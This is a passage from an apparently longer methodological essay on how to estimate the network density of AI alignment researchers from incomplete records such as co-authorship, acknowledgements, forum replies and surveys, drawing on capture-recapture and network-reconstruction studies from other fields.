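Rose and Georg's figures for earlier years also show that density can fall in a growing field while researchers gain contacts. Between 1999 and 2011 the network with thank-you notes grew from 3,154 people to 7,186, and its density fell from 0.0022 to 0.0013. Mean degree rose from 6.8 to 9.4, so the average researcher had more contacts, although Rose and Georg suggest that collaboration did not keep up with the number of researchers. Density fell because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Alignment has grown much faster than finance did, so its density could easily have fallen while its researchers were talking to more people than before.

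### Missing ties and the shape of the field

A public record can miss most ties between people and still show which groups they belong to. At the research centre that Pepe studied, close circles of co-authors overlapped with circles of acquaintances. If that held in alignment, a co-authorship network would show roughly which researchers belong together.

The finance data don't contradict this, but they show that the same kind of record can badly misrepresent the links between groups. Two people who write papers together probably know each other's friends, while a reader from another university or field may be the only link between two circles. Leaving out those readers splits the network into hundreds of pieces, though each piece may accurately show a small group. Pepe's result also comes from a single centre, whose members had an institutional reason to meet.

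Thank-you notes also contain information that co-authorship lacks. Rose and Georg predicted how much each researcher would publish over the next three years. Compared with a basic forecast, adding information from the co-authorship network reduced the error by 10 percent, adding the network with thank-you notes reduced it by 12.5 percent, and adding both reduced it by 15 percent.

A much larger study of political science, *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact* (Danús, Dinneen and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It compared co-authorship with acknowledgements and found that scholars outside the informal network had less influential publications. The study covers 129,750 articles by around 86,000 authors from 2003 to 2023, according to Reissman's *Want To Succeed in Academia?*, an article published by the university school where two of the researchers work.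 The difference remained after matching scholars on gender, seniority, methods, region and the prestige of their institution. Matching can't rule out that people ask certain researchers for comments because those researchers are already the best.

Reissman describes the informal network as "larger and denser" than the co-authorship network but gives no density figures. Given the finance example, the phrase is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to whole networks or largest components, and whether both networks contain the same people. The claim that the informal network is larger is safer than the claim that it is denser.

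Thank-you notes also have gaps. About a quarter of the political scientists received no thanks in any article, according to Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties ‘more important’ than co-authorship* (2026). The articles alone don't show whether each of them was isolated or gave advice that went unacknowledged.

*The structure of informal support in the production of scientific knowledge* (Park and Tsvetkova, 2025) compares the same pair of networks in sociology, using articles published in ten leading journals between 2000 and 2009. The acknowledgement network was again more cohesive. The paper also reports that scholars who draw heavily on informal support tend to work in smaller teams. If so, co-authorship underestimates some people's contacts far more than others'. In a co-authorship network, a sociologist who writes alone but sends every draft to fifteen colleagues looks less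 connected than one who writes with four co-authors and consults nobody else.

### How far the results carry over to alignment

Three of these studies cover finance, political science and sociology, where teams are usually small and authors often thank people who read their drafts. Rose and Georg chose finance partly because informal collaboration is more common in economics than in most natural sciences. The tenfold increase they found is therefore probably near the top of the range, and applying it directly to alignment would be a mistake.

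Fields differ widely in how often authors thank people by name. Paul-Hus and colleagues used software to find the names of people thanked in about a million journal articles from 2015, all of which acknowledged a source of funding. Authors thanked at least one person by name in 55 percent of the social science articles, but in only 27 percent in engineering and technology and 23 percent in mathematics. Since most machine learning papers appear at conferences, even the engineering figure is only a rough guide to alignment.

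Team size matters at least as much. Each author is tied to every other author and to every person thanked, so a paper with *a* authors and *t* people thanked produces *a*(*a* − 1)/2 co-authorship ties and *a* × *t* acknowledgement ties. The table uses roughly the average numbers of authors and people thanked that Rose and Georg report for finance and Paul-Hus and colleagues report for the other two fields.

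| Field | Authors | People thanked | Co-authorship ties | Ties from thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Social sciences | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Physics | 11 | 1 | 55 | 11 |

The physics average is high because a few collaborations have thousands of authors, but the contrast is still useful. Acknowledgements add sixteen ties for every co-authorship tie in the finance paper, but only one for every five co-authorship ties in the physics paper.

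Alignment work ranges from forum posts by one person to preprints with dozens of authors. A solo post that thanks five readers adds five acknowledgment ties but no co-authorship ties. A company paper with 40 authors and no acknowledgments adds 780 co-authorship ties. Counting acknowledgments could therefore change a map of the theorists substantially but barely change a map of the large experimental teams. If both groups are mapped together, the few papers with very long author lists could hide this difference.

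It isn't clear which field the theorists most resemble. *Beyond funding*, a study of acknowledgements across disciplines, reviews earlier work that associated thanks for comments and discussion with theoretical and social research, and with less co-authorship. Philosophers have similar habits, and Petrovich (2021) mapped informal collaboration among analytic philosophers using the thanks in 2,073 articles. But mathematicians, whose methods are closer to some alignment theory, have the shortest author lists and the fewest people thanked of any discipline that Paul-Hus and colleagues examined. A theorist who follows the customs of mathematics will therefore look isolated in both co-authorship and acknowledgement networks.

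*Attribution of credit in acknowledgements* explains that acknowledgements are voluntary and follow mostly unwritten norms, so authors who thank few people may still have discussed their work privately with many. Paul-Hus and colleagues also found that people who write alone usually thank the most people, and that in several fields the number of people thanked falls as the author list grows. They infer that in some fields people become authors for help that would only be acknowledged in others. In those fields, co-authorship already includes much of the informal contact, so a map of joint papers misses less than the finance figures suggest.

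The fields differ more in who employs their researchers. Rose and Georg left out commenters whom authors described as central bankers or industry professionals, who were marginal to a study of academics. The same rule in alignment would remove the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Including them would not solve the problem, because company staff who comment in private out of caution may also ask authors not to thank them by name. Acknowledgements would then be least complete for the people whom forum records already miss. Academics have more reason to name each other, since thanks are a small form of credit and people often return them.

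Finally, thank-you notes exist only for published work. The participant who joined drafts by accident said that many are published much later or never, and companies also hold back some of their research. Rose and Georg's finance papers all reached a journal, so their data can't show how much advice researchers give on projects that fail. In alignment, discussion that persuades an author to abandon an idea may be some of the most valuable, but it isn't recorded in co-author lists or thank-you notes. Interviews like Laudel's could recover some of it. A researcher could ask a few dozen alignment authors to name the people who commented on their last finished project and their last abandoned one, then check how many of those names appear in any public record.

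## The view that the missing ties can be estimated

Interviews would show how much a public record misses for the people who agree to take part. Statisticians can extend such partial evidence to a whole population, including members nobody observed, by comparing overlapping records, modeling the errors in repeated observations, or surveying a sample. Biologists, epidemiologists and economists use these methods, but no one seems to have tried them on alignment researchers. The evidence below comes from other fields, and the alignment figures are invented.

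### Overlap between two records

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch and later making a second. If 30 percent of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about 30 percent of the fish.

The same reasoning works for ties. Suppose that, among 500 researchers, a co-authorship record shows 300 ties and an acknowledgement record shows 200, and that 60 ties appear in both. The co-authorship record contains 30 percent of the ties in the acknowledgement record. If it also contains 30 percent of all ties, the total is 300 × 200 / 60, or 1,000. The two records together show 440 different ties, so 560 are missing. There are 124,750 possible pairs among 500 researchers, so the estimate raises density from 0.35 to 0.80 percent.

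Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, used this method to estimate the number of links in a network. They used three collections of statements that one thing causes another, such as a virus causing sickness, which together held 23,239 links. From the overlap, they estimated that about 10.2 million such links exist and that the collections held 0.198 percent of them, give or take 0.174 percentage points. The margin is almost as large as the percentage itself, which tends to happen when few links appear in more than one collection. The alignment example has more overlap, and the same formulas give a total of 1,006 with a standard error of 98, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 800 to 1,200.

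Other errors can easily be larger. Both records must cover the same people and period and use compatible definitions of a tie, and neither may contain false ties. If 60 of the 300 co-authorship ties join people on long author lists who have never communicated, and none of those pairs appears in the acknowledgements, the correct estimate is 240 × 200 / 60 = 800. The analyst must also recognise when a tie appears in both records. Berenberg and Bagrow had to merge differently worded descriptions of the same cause, and forum pseudonyms would create a similar problem in alignment. An analyst who overlooks 12 of the 60 shared ties would calculate 300 × 200 / 48 = 1,250.

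### Records that are not independent

The method also assumes that a tie in one record is as likely as any other tie to appear in the other record. Petersen made this assumption in 1896, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), and later statisticians have looked for ways to relax it.

It often fails because some ties are easier to find than others. Two people who work together constantly may well write a joint paper and thank each other elsewhere, while two who talk twice a year may do neither. The table shows a field where this happens, with the two records independent within each kind of tie.

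| | Close ties | Loose ties | All ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| In the co-authorship record | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| In the acknowledgement record | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| In both | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 100 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, but the field has 1,500 ties. Close ties make up more than half of the overlap, so the records look more complete than they are and the estimate is too low. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes this positive dependence as common in public health and demography. An analyst who could separate close from loose ties would get the right answer by estimating each group separately. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods* relies on the same idea, since it requires independence only among members with similar characteristics. But public records don't show directly how close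 a tie is.

Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. Authors don't thank their co-authors in a joint paper, so a pair can appear in both records only if one thanks the other in a different paper. If everyone had written only one paper, no tie could appear in both records and the formula would divide by zero.

Records that cover different parts of a field have a similar effect. Suppose there are 500 ties among applied researchers and 500 among theorists. A conference record shows half of the applied ties and a tenth of the theoretical ones, 300 in all. A forum record shows a tenth of the applied ties and three-tenths of the theoretical ones, 200 in all. On average only 40 ties appear in both, so the estimate is 1,500 instead of the true 1,000. Alignment could easily have this problem, because theorists publish more on the forum and applied researchers more in preprints.

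With a third record, the analyst can allow each pair of records to be dependent. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) does this with three lists of people who inject drugs in Brussels. One list came from fieldwork, one from two treatment centres and one from a shelter, and together they contained 306 different people. The fieldwork list had 169 people, the shelter's had 90, and 56 were on both. Those two lists alone give an estimate of 272, fewer than the 306 people already seen, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of strong positive dependence.

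With all three lists, the number of people on no list is estimated by a fraction. The numerator is the product of four counts, which are the people found on only the first list, only the second, only the third, and all three. The denominator is the product of the numbers found on each combination of exactly two lists. For Brussels this gives (89 × 103 × 21 × 27) / (24 × 29 × 13), or about 574 unseen people, for a total of 880 (95 percent confidence interval 505 to 1,835). The calculation still assumes that the dependence between two lists is equally strong for people on the third list and people not on it, which nobody can check for the people on no list.

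An analyst might prefer to estimate each researcher's missing ties separately. In *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling*, Flaxman and Vera (2007) estimated the missing connections of each network that makes up the internet by comparing the connections visible from different starting points. The observations were not independent, so they paired up the starting points, made an estimate from each pair and took the median. In simulations this worked well on purely random networks, but on one type of network with large hubs it was sometimes less accurate than making no correction.

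Flaxman and Vera's results on real data also show how easily a correction can mislead. The average number of connections doubled, from 6.29 to 12.66, but almost all of the increase came from dropping every network with fewer than three connections. The uncorrected average among the remaining networks was already 12.52. In the alignment example, almost everyone would be dropped, because Flaxman and Vera required at least three shared connections for an estimate, and 60 shared ties among 500 people average only 0.24 per person.

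The method estimates only the number of ties that had some chance of appearing in the records. Adding more records does not help with ties that could not appear in any of them. If another 500 ties existed only in a company's internal chat, the counts in the first example would not change, and the estimate would still be 1,000.

### Correcting for detection and false-tie rates

Error models allow for false ties as well as missing ones. Let d be the true density, a the detection rate and b the false-tie rate. Real ties contribute a × d to the observed density, and pairs without a tie contribute b × (1 − d). So:

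observed density = a × d + b × (1 − d)

d = (observed density − b) / (a − b)

The table shows the true density when the observed density is 1 percent.

| Detection rate | No false ties | False-tie rate 0.1% | False-tie rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Even a small false-tie rate can distort the record of a sparse network, because it applies to nearly every pair. Among 500 people, with a detection rate of 0.3, a false-tie rate of 0.5 percent produces about 600 false ties, roughly half of all recorded ties.

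Even an analyst who knows both rates exactly can misestimate the density of a small network. Chang, Kolaczyk and Yao (2018), in *Estimation of Subgraph Densities in Noisy Networks*, give an example with 15 points and 19 ties, a density of 0.181. After they add random errors, with a detection rate of 85 percent and a false-tie rate of 5 percent, the network has 24 ties, a density of 0.229. Putting those rates into the formula gives 0.223, barely closer to the true density, because the random errors happened to include more false ties than the rates predict. Such chance differences tend to average out in larger networks.

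When the rates are unknown, a single record gives one equation with three unknowns. Chang and colleagues proved that no other use of that record gets round the problem, at least without further assumptions about the network. Two records are enough if they have the same error rates and the analyst already knows one of those rates. If s is the share of all pairs that appear in both records, then:

d = (observed density − b)² / (s − 2b × observed density + b²)

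With no false ties, this becomes the overlap estimate from the previous method. Suppose each record has a density of 1 percent and 0.3 percent of all pairs are tied in both. The true density is 3.3 percent with no false ties, 2.7 percent if b is 0.1 percent, and 0.9 percent if b is 0.5 percent. A small number of false ties can therefore make an overlap estimate far too high. With three records, Chang and colleagues can estimate the density and both rates together.

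### How repeated observations give the rates

*Network structure from rich but noisy data* (Newman, 2017) shows how this works when there are many observations. Newman used records from eight consecutive Wednesdays of an earlier study, in which 96 American university students carried phones that recorded when they were near one another. On any one Wednesday, friends may miss each other and strangers may pass in the street, but over eight weeks friends should be near each other much more often than strangers.

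The calculation starts with guesses for a, b and d, which give a probability that each pair has a tie. These probabilities are then used to update the guesses. The new detection rate is the share of days on which pairs appeared together, with each pair weighted by its probability of having a tie. The new false-tie rate is the same share, but with each pair weighted by its probability of not having a tie. The new density is the average probability of a tie over all pairs. These steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

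For a pair seen together on k of n days, the probability of a tie is T / (T + F), where:

T = d × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

F = (1 − d) × bᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

T is the chance that the pair has a tie and is seen together on exactly those days, and F is the chance that it has no tie but is still seen together on exactly those days. Newman estimated a detection rate of 0.42, a false-tie rate of 0.004 and a density of 3.4 percent. With these values, a pair seen together once has about a 7 percent chance of having a tie, and a pair seen together twice has a 93 percent chance. False sightings were rare for any one pair, but so many pairs had no tie that more than one in five of the ties observed on a given day were false.

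Newman also analysed a survey in which students at an American high school named their friends. Both students in a friendship could report it, and Newman gave each student their own error rates. On average, students reported 61 percent of their real friendships, and about a third of the friendships they reported were false. The survey limited students to ten names, which may explain some of the unreported friendships.

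The observations can come from different sources. *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (2018) combines several techniques, none of them very reliable on its own. In alignment, an analyst could use three records: co-authorship, acknowledgements and forum replies. The seven unknowns would be the density and each record's detection rate and false-tie rate. Each pair of researchers can appear in none, some or all of the records, which gives eight possible combinations. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100 percent, so only seven are free to vary. That is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns, but it leaves nothing to test whether the records are independent.

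Another option is to estimate density from repeated snapshots of one record. *Inference for subgraph densities in noisy dynamic networks* (MacDonald and Kolaczyk, 2026) shows that three snapshots can be enough, even if ties form and end between them. Comparing the density at the beginning and end of a period takes at least five. The paper applies the method to brain scans. The model requires the same people in every snapshot, which is a problem for using forum replies from three successive years because alignment has gained many new researchers. It also assumes that every pair without a tie is equally likely to form one.

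These models work best when errors are random. If two researchers talk only in private, their exchanges are missing from the forum every year, and the model's estimate of the probability that they have a tie falls with each year of data. That estimate can rise for two employees who never communicate but appear together on their company's long author lists every year.

Young, Cantwell and Newman (2020), in *Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data*, offer a more flexible version, with free code. The analyst specifies how observations depend on ties, how likely each tie was before seeing the data, and what values the unknown rates might take. The program then generates thousands of networks that fit the data, and the analyst can calculate density or clustering in each and report the spread. They tested it on 13 dolphins, using counts of how often each pair swam close together.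 The model estimated that pairs with a tie did so 14.4 times on average and pairs without one 0.63 times, and most pairs clearly belonged to one group or the other.

Alignment researchers are unlikely to divide so neatly. Young and colleagues also assume that observations of different pairs are independent, and they mention surveys that limit how many people a respondent can name as an exception. A 50-author paper violates this assumption much more severely, because it adds all 1,225 of its ties at once. An analyst would need to model the paper as a single event or leave it out.

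Some methods use only one record but add assumptions about the network's structure. Tiago Peixoto's *Reconstructing Networks with Unknown and Heterogeneous Errors* (2018), covered in the review *Reconstructing networks* (2020), assumes that people fall into groups with characteristic patterns of ties. A missing tie inside a dense group then looks like an error, as does an isolated tie between two groups with no other contact. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested a similar idea in *Missing and spurious interactions and the reconstruction of complex networks* (2010) by adding and removing ties at random. Their reconstructions were usually closer to the true network, though the uncorrected data did better on a few measures.

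Applying this to alignment research seems risky. If safety and ethics researchers talk privately but seldom write together, a method that learns from the visible groups will probably miss their private ties, and may even remove some of the few real ties in the data.

### Asking researchers about their contacts

A survey can find conversations that left no record. If a random sample of 50 out of 500 researchers name an average of 12 contacts in the field, mean degree is about 12 and density is 12 / 499, or 2.4 percent. If the number of contacts has a standard deviation of 10, sampling error gives a range of about 9 to 15 contacts, or 1.8 to 3.0 percent. The calculation doesn't use detection or false-tie rates, but it depends on how well people remember their contacts.

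A sample is much less informative about paths and components. When 50 of 500 people answer, 81 percent of all pairs include nobody from the sample, so most ties could still be missing from the map even if every answer were perfect.

Drawing a random sample also requires a list of the field's members. Without such a list, researchers can ask each respondent to recruit some of their contacts, a method that *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (2026) reviews. People with many contacts are more likely to be invited, so the analyst weights each person by one divided by their number of contacts. Suppose half the field has five contacts each and the other half has 20, so the true mean is 12.5. If people are recruited in proportion to their contacts, 80 percent of the sample will have 20 contacts, and the unweighted average will be 17, which the weights correct to 12.5.

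The standard version of this method assumes that everyone belongs to one connected network, so anyone using it to study whether alignment researchers form isolated circles would be assuming part of the answer.

### Counts instead of names

Researchers may not want to name the people they talk to, especially if they work at a company. A survey can ask for counts instead, such as how many people they know who work on interpretability. Economists call these counts aggregated relational data.

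The network scale-up method uses such counts to estimate the size of a group. *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone with 100 contacts, two of whom inject drugs. If those contacts are typical of the population, 2 percent of the population injects drugs, or six million people out of 300 million.

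*An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026), which applies the method to peer-to-peer computer networks, describes two ways to average across several respondents. Suppose one researcher has 10 contacts and another has 40, and each knows two people at AI companies. Their individual shares are 20 and 5 percent, which average to 12.5 percent, but pooling their contacts gives four people out of 50, or 8 percent. The first calculation weights both researchers equally, and the second gives more weight to the one with more contacts.

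The method also works in reverse, to estimate how many contacts a person has. The usual approach, described in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014), is to ask people how many contacts they have in groups of known size. For example, 125 of the 500 researchers might belong to a few groups with public membership lists, such as a fellowship cohort and the speakers at a workshop. Someone who talks to five of those 125 talks to 4 percent of them, which gives an estimate of 20 contacts in the whole field. If the group sizes are unknown, a survey may have to estimate them too, as in *Survey-Based Estimation of Probe Group Sizes in the Network Scale-up Method* (2025), a case study from Jordan.

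The estimate depends on which groups are used. A company employee who talks mainly to colleagues may know few fellows or workshop speakers, so the calculation would give far too few contacts for that person. Including company teams would help, but only if the companies disclose the teams' sizes.

Breza and colleagues use counts to estimate the shape of a whole network. About 30 percent of households in a village answer five to eight questions, such as how many households they know in which an adult has recently had typhoid, malaria or cholera. A short census records the same traits and some basic facts for every household. The analyst then fits a model in which each household has a general tendency to form ties and a position in an imaginary social space, where nearby households are more likely to know each other. If the people who know many households with one trait also know many with another,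 the model places those two groups close together. The analyst uses the census data to place the households that were not asked the questions, then generates many possible networks from the model and calculates the measures of interest in each.

Breza and colleagues tested the method on 75 Indian villages, with nearly 16,500 households, where researchers had already mapped the full networks. Counts from 30 percent of households reproduced many features of the real networks reasonably well. The team estimates that collecting these counts costs 70 to 80 percent less than mapping a full network.

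The method would be harder to apply to alignment researchers, because it requires basic facts about everyone, including people who do not answer. A two-dimensional version of the model would also misrepresent four organisations whose staff all mix equally, because four groups cannot all be the same distance apart on a flat surface.

Counts are also better for estimating how many ties exist than for identifying who has them. Tseng (2026), in *Network recovery from aggregated relational data*, studied a network of two hidden communities in which everyone reports how many people they know in each of several groups. If the number of groups stays fixed as the network grows, in some cases no method can reliably recover how likely particular pairs are to have a tie, although a full list of ties would be enough. In the worst case, every group contains equal numbers from both communities. If two people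 in the same group but different communities swapped communities, the expected counts between groups would stay exactly the same, and the overall pattern of answers would change only slightly. This makes bridges between communities hard to find, but it doesn't harm the density estimate, because a person's counts still add up to their number of contacts.

### If lab staff do not answer

Suppose 150 of the 500 researchers work at AI companies and none of them takes part in the survey, while the other 350 all do. Respondents report an average of 10 contacts each, seven outside the companies and three inside. Their answers identify 1,225 ties between respondents and 1,050 between respondents and company staff, so only the ties among company staff are missing.

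| Average contacts of company staff with one another | Total ties | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,275 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2,575 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 3,775 | 3.0% |
| 149 (everyone knows everyone) | 13,450 | 10.8% |

An analyst who assumes that company staff also have 10 contacts each would report 2.0 percent. That is probably too low, because staff share offices and internal chat. In Kossinets's simulations, mean degree was still accurate enough at this level of non-response, but the missing people were selected at random, whereas here they are likely to know each other.

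Partial participation could introduce a different bias, because the employees who feel free to answer may be the ones who already talk to outsiders. Their answers would then exaggerate how open the companies are. Asking for counts might persuade a few more people to take part, but an employee whose company forbids discussing internal work may refuse to give even a count.

A survey could also measure the error rates of public records. Researchers could look in the record for 200 ties that respondents name, then ask the people in 200 recorded ties whether they really communicate. If 60 of the named ties are on record, the detection rate is 0.3. If 40 of the recorded ties are false, an observed density of 1 percent falls to 0.8 percent once false ties are removed. Dividing by the detection rate gives a true density of about 2.7 percent. Sampling error would give a range of roughly 2.1 to 3.3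 percent, or somewhat wider if many of the ties involve the same people.

### Rates that nobody has measured

No one appears to have done this for alignment, so the rates these corrections need are unknown. Rates from finance would be a poor substitute, because its teams are smaller and its authors thank more people.

In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue that adding more lists of the same kind does not solve the problem for overlap methods. Any estimate of the unobserved cases depends on an assumption about how they relate to the observed ones, and the data cannot test that assumption. Two models can fit the records equally well and give different totals. The figures of 300, 200 and 60, for example, fit both a field with 1,000 ties and independent records and the field with 100 close and 1,400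 loose ties. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts should not give an estimate if they cannot justify their assumption from what they know about the records.

Sun and colleagues accept that the data cannot settle the total, but they report a range. They describe dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 if the records are independent, higher if a tie in one record is more likely to be in the other, and lower if it is less likely. For two records:

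total = ties seen + odds ratio × (ties only in the first × ties only in the second / ties in both)

In the alignment example, this is 440 + odds ratio × (240 × 140 / 60).

| Odds ratio | Total ties | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 720 | 0.58% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.80% |
| 2 | 1,560 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 3,240 | 2.60% |

The field with close and loose ties has an odds ratio of about 1.9. An analyst who thinks the odds ratio lies between 0.5 and 2 can report a density of 0.58 to 1.25 percent, before allowing for chance. The lower limit is safer because a hidden channel can only add ties, though false ties in the records could still make that limit too high.

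The range is only as reliable as the limits on the odds ratio, as the Brussels study shows. Sun and colleagues thought the three lists were positively dependent. With odds ratios between 1 and 3, one of their methods gave a range of 429 to 561 people, and with odds ratios up to 10 it gave 436 to 1,310. The earlier estimate of 880 falls outside the narrower range and would be right only if the odds ratio between the fieldwork and shelter lists were almost 10.

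An analyst who can't defend any limits on the odds ratio can still work backwards from a decision. For example, a funder might act differently only if density were above 2 percent. That density would mean about 2,500 ties among the 500 researchers, which implies an odds ratio of 3.7. People who know how alignment researchers write papers and thank each other could then debate whether dependence that strong is plausible.

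## The view that no single density figure can be recovered

A funder who would act if the density were above 2 percent must first decide who belongs to the field, because a different list of members gives a different density. Some network researchers think such choices matter so much that a single figure for a loosely bounded group means very little. They were writing about organisations, criminals and epidemics, and nobody seems to have argued this at length about alignment research.

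In 1983, the sociologists Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky warned, in a passage that Kossinets quotes, that leaving out key ties through oversight or reliance on convenient data can "render an entire analysis meaningless". Sparrow (1991), in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, applied a similar argument to density. Criminal groups overlap, and many figures are important because they are connected to several groups, so there is no obvious rule for whom to include. Sparrow concluded that these fuzzy boundaries make precise measures of a whole network, including density, almost meaningless.

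Sparrow still recommends network analysis to the police, mainly for finding people whose removal would break a network apart or lengthen the routes through it. Alignment researchers are much easier to study than criminals, since most of them publish under their own names and many would probably answer a survey. But their groups overlap as criminal groups do, because one person may work at a company, mentor fellows and post on a forum.

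Sceptics argue that density depends on who counts as a member and what counts as a tie, so even an analyst with a copy of every message would get a different figure for each set of definitions. They also argue that once the definitions are fixed, public records may not be enough to recover the density.

### Density depends on who counts as a member

If each person in a group of n people has 10 contacts within the group, its density is 10 / (n − 1). Density is therefore about 5 percent in a group of 200 and about 0.5 percent in a group of 2,000, even though people in both groups have the same number of contacts.

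In a real field, widening the boundary changes the average number of contacts too. The table starts with university and non-profit researchers and adds one group at a time. The numbers are invented and assume that every tie is recorded.

| Group added | People so far | Ties so far | Mean degree | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University and non-profit researchers | 200 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0% |
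| AI company staff | 350 | 2,425 | 13.9 | 4.0% |
| Fellows in training programmes | 500 | 3,400 | 13.6 | 2.7% |
| Policy researchers | 600 | 4,075 | 13.6 | 2.3% |
| Forum regulars | 1,000 | 5,050 | 10.1 | 1.0% |

Density falls by four-fifths from the first row to the last, while mean degree is almost the same in both. The funder with the 2 percent threshold would act under four of these boundaries but not the fifth. The choice of boundary can therefore matter more than a statistical correction for missing ties.

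A narrow boundary also leaves out influences on the people inside it. Kossinets cites a study of romantic relationships at a large urban high school. More than half of the relationships pupils reported were with people outside the school, but the researchers analysed only the network inside it. A map of university and non-profit researchers would likewise omit everything they learn from company staff.

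Marin and Wellman (2011) use cardiology researchers to illustrate the usual rules for deciding who belongs to a network. A rule based on position might include everyone employed in a hospital cardiology department, and one based on events might include everyone who attended at least two cardiology conferences in three years. In alignment, a position-based rule would leave out independent researchers, and an event-based rule would leave out people who rarely travel. A third kind of rule starts with a few known members and adds their contacts. The resulting network tends to be connected because each new person is added through a tie to someone already in it. If the analyst follows only public ties, this rule also misses people who communicate only in private.

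None of these rules is correct for every purpose. In *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, Small, Perry and colleagues (2021) summarise the 1983 argument as a requirement that the boundary match the social process under study. A study of how fast a new safety technique spreads should include the company engineers who might use it. A study of premature agreement over what to fund should include the funders and their advisers, and could probably leave out most forum regulars. Both studies could calculate a sound density, but for different groups.

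This advice is harder to follow in a field without clear boundaries. Nowell, Velez and colleagues (2018) write in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains* that network measures are highly sensitive to boundary decisions, and that boundaries become harder to draw as the problem grows more complex. Alignment is a difficult case because it includes machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and policy.

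### Density depends on what counts as a tie

Sparrow also objected to treating a relationship as either present or absent, because contact grows and fades over time. Suppose each of 500 researchers discusses work with five people a month, three of them regular contacts and two new each month. The same behavior gives each researcher five ties and the network a density of 1.0 percent if contacts are counted over one month, but 27 ties and a density of 5.4 percent if they are counted over a year.

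Survey design can also change the figure. Kossinets simulated surveys that limit how many names each person can give. When a tie counted if either person named the other, the limit had to be at least 1.5 times the average number of contacts to keep mean degree within 10 percent of its true value. When both people had to name each other, the limit had to be 5.5 times the average. In a field where people average 10 contacts, a survey would need room for 15 names under the first rule and 55 under the second. The limits are so high because a few people have far more contacts than average, and a short form leaves out most of their contacts.

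### How much random loss each measure can take

Once the analyst has fixed the members and the kind of tie, the remaining problem is missing data. Kossinets tested its effects using data on physicists who wrote 22,016 papers, with an average of 3.5 papers per author and 2.66 authors per paper. Kossinets removed papers, authors or survey answers at random and recomputed five statistics, averaging 50 runs for each amount removed. One of these statistics, degree correlation, is positive when people with many contacts tend to have ties to each other.

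The table shows roughly how much could go missing before the error passed 10 percent, and the direction of the error.

| Measure | Papers missing | Authors missing | People not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 14%, too low | 10%, too low | 30%, too low |
| Clustering | 25%, too high | Still under 10% error with half missing | 35%, too low |
| Degree correlation | 30%, too high | No limit given, too high | 35%, too low |
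| Size of largest component | 15%, too low | 8%, too low | No limit given |
| Mean path length | 40%, too high | 30%, too high | 50%, too high |

Some of these limits are uncertain. The paper's text puts the limit for path length at 20 percent of papers or authors, well below the figures in its table. It also calls estimates of the largest component good when at least 70 percent of people respond. Kossinets dropped degree correlation from the table in the 2006 journal version because a percentage error makes little sense for a measure that can be negative.

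Density is not among the five, but its error follows from the error in mean degree. If papers or survey answers are missing but the list of members is complete, density is too low by the same percentage as mean degree. If people are missing at random, density hardly changes, because removing 10 percent of them removes about 19 percent of both the ties and the possible pairs. That result is a poor guide to alignment, where the missing people may be unusually well connected.

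Path length fell in the seven-person example because the largest component shrank to four people. Among the physicists it rose at first, because the missing ties left longer routes between people. It fell only after the network broke into small pieces, which happened when about 90 percent of papers or 75 percent of authors were missing.

### Why clustering can be wrong in either direction

In the seven-person example, two people shared a contact in 26 cases, and in eight of those the two had no tie with each other. In all eight, the two knew their shared contact through different texts. For example, A knew C from the first paper, and D knew C from the private document. Deleting that document removed all eight of these cases but only three of the 18 in which the two people had a tie. That left 15 cases, all with a tie, so clustering rose to 1.00. Kossinets found the same effect among the physicists.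 Each paper joins all its authors to one another, and removing papers separates these groups but leaves most of them intact.

Survey non-response makes groups look less connected than they are. If D and E both ignore a survey, their colleagues still report talking to them, so the map loses only the tie between D and E. But C, F and G each know both of them, so D and E now count three times as two people with a common contact and no tie. Losing that one tie out of 11 lowers clustering from 0.69 to 0.45.

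### The limits do not transfer to other fields

Kossinets also ran the tests on random networks with the same numbers of authors and papers, and some limits changed a great deal. For clustering, the limit on missing papers was 25 percent in the physics network but only 10 percent in the random ones. For the largest component, it was 15 percent in the physics network and 35 percent in the random ones. To find the limits for alignment, an analyst would therefore need to know the shape of the complete network, which is unknown because data are missing.

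Overlap between papers protects a network map from missing data less than expected. Many physicists wrote several papers with the same colleagues, and Kossinets calculated that about 40 percent of papers could be missing without much effect if all papers had similar numbers of authors. In fact, the error in mean degree passed the 10 percent limit when only 14 percent were missing. Kossinets suggests that a few important collaborations held local groups together, so losing one of them distorted the map more than losing an ordinary paper.

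### A private channel disappears all at once

Kossinets calls the assumption of random loss "a big simplification" and points out that missing ties usually come in groups, because people form ties in shared settings. The physics simulation tests this only for very small groups. The 14 percent of papers it removes, about 3,100, have fewer than three authors each on average. This approximates thousands of private drafts scattered across a field reasonably well, but it is a poor model of a closed Slack workspace or a company's internal documents, which can hide hundreds of ties among the same few dozen people.

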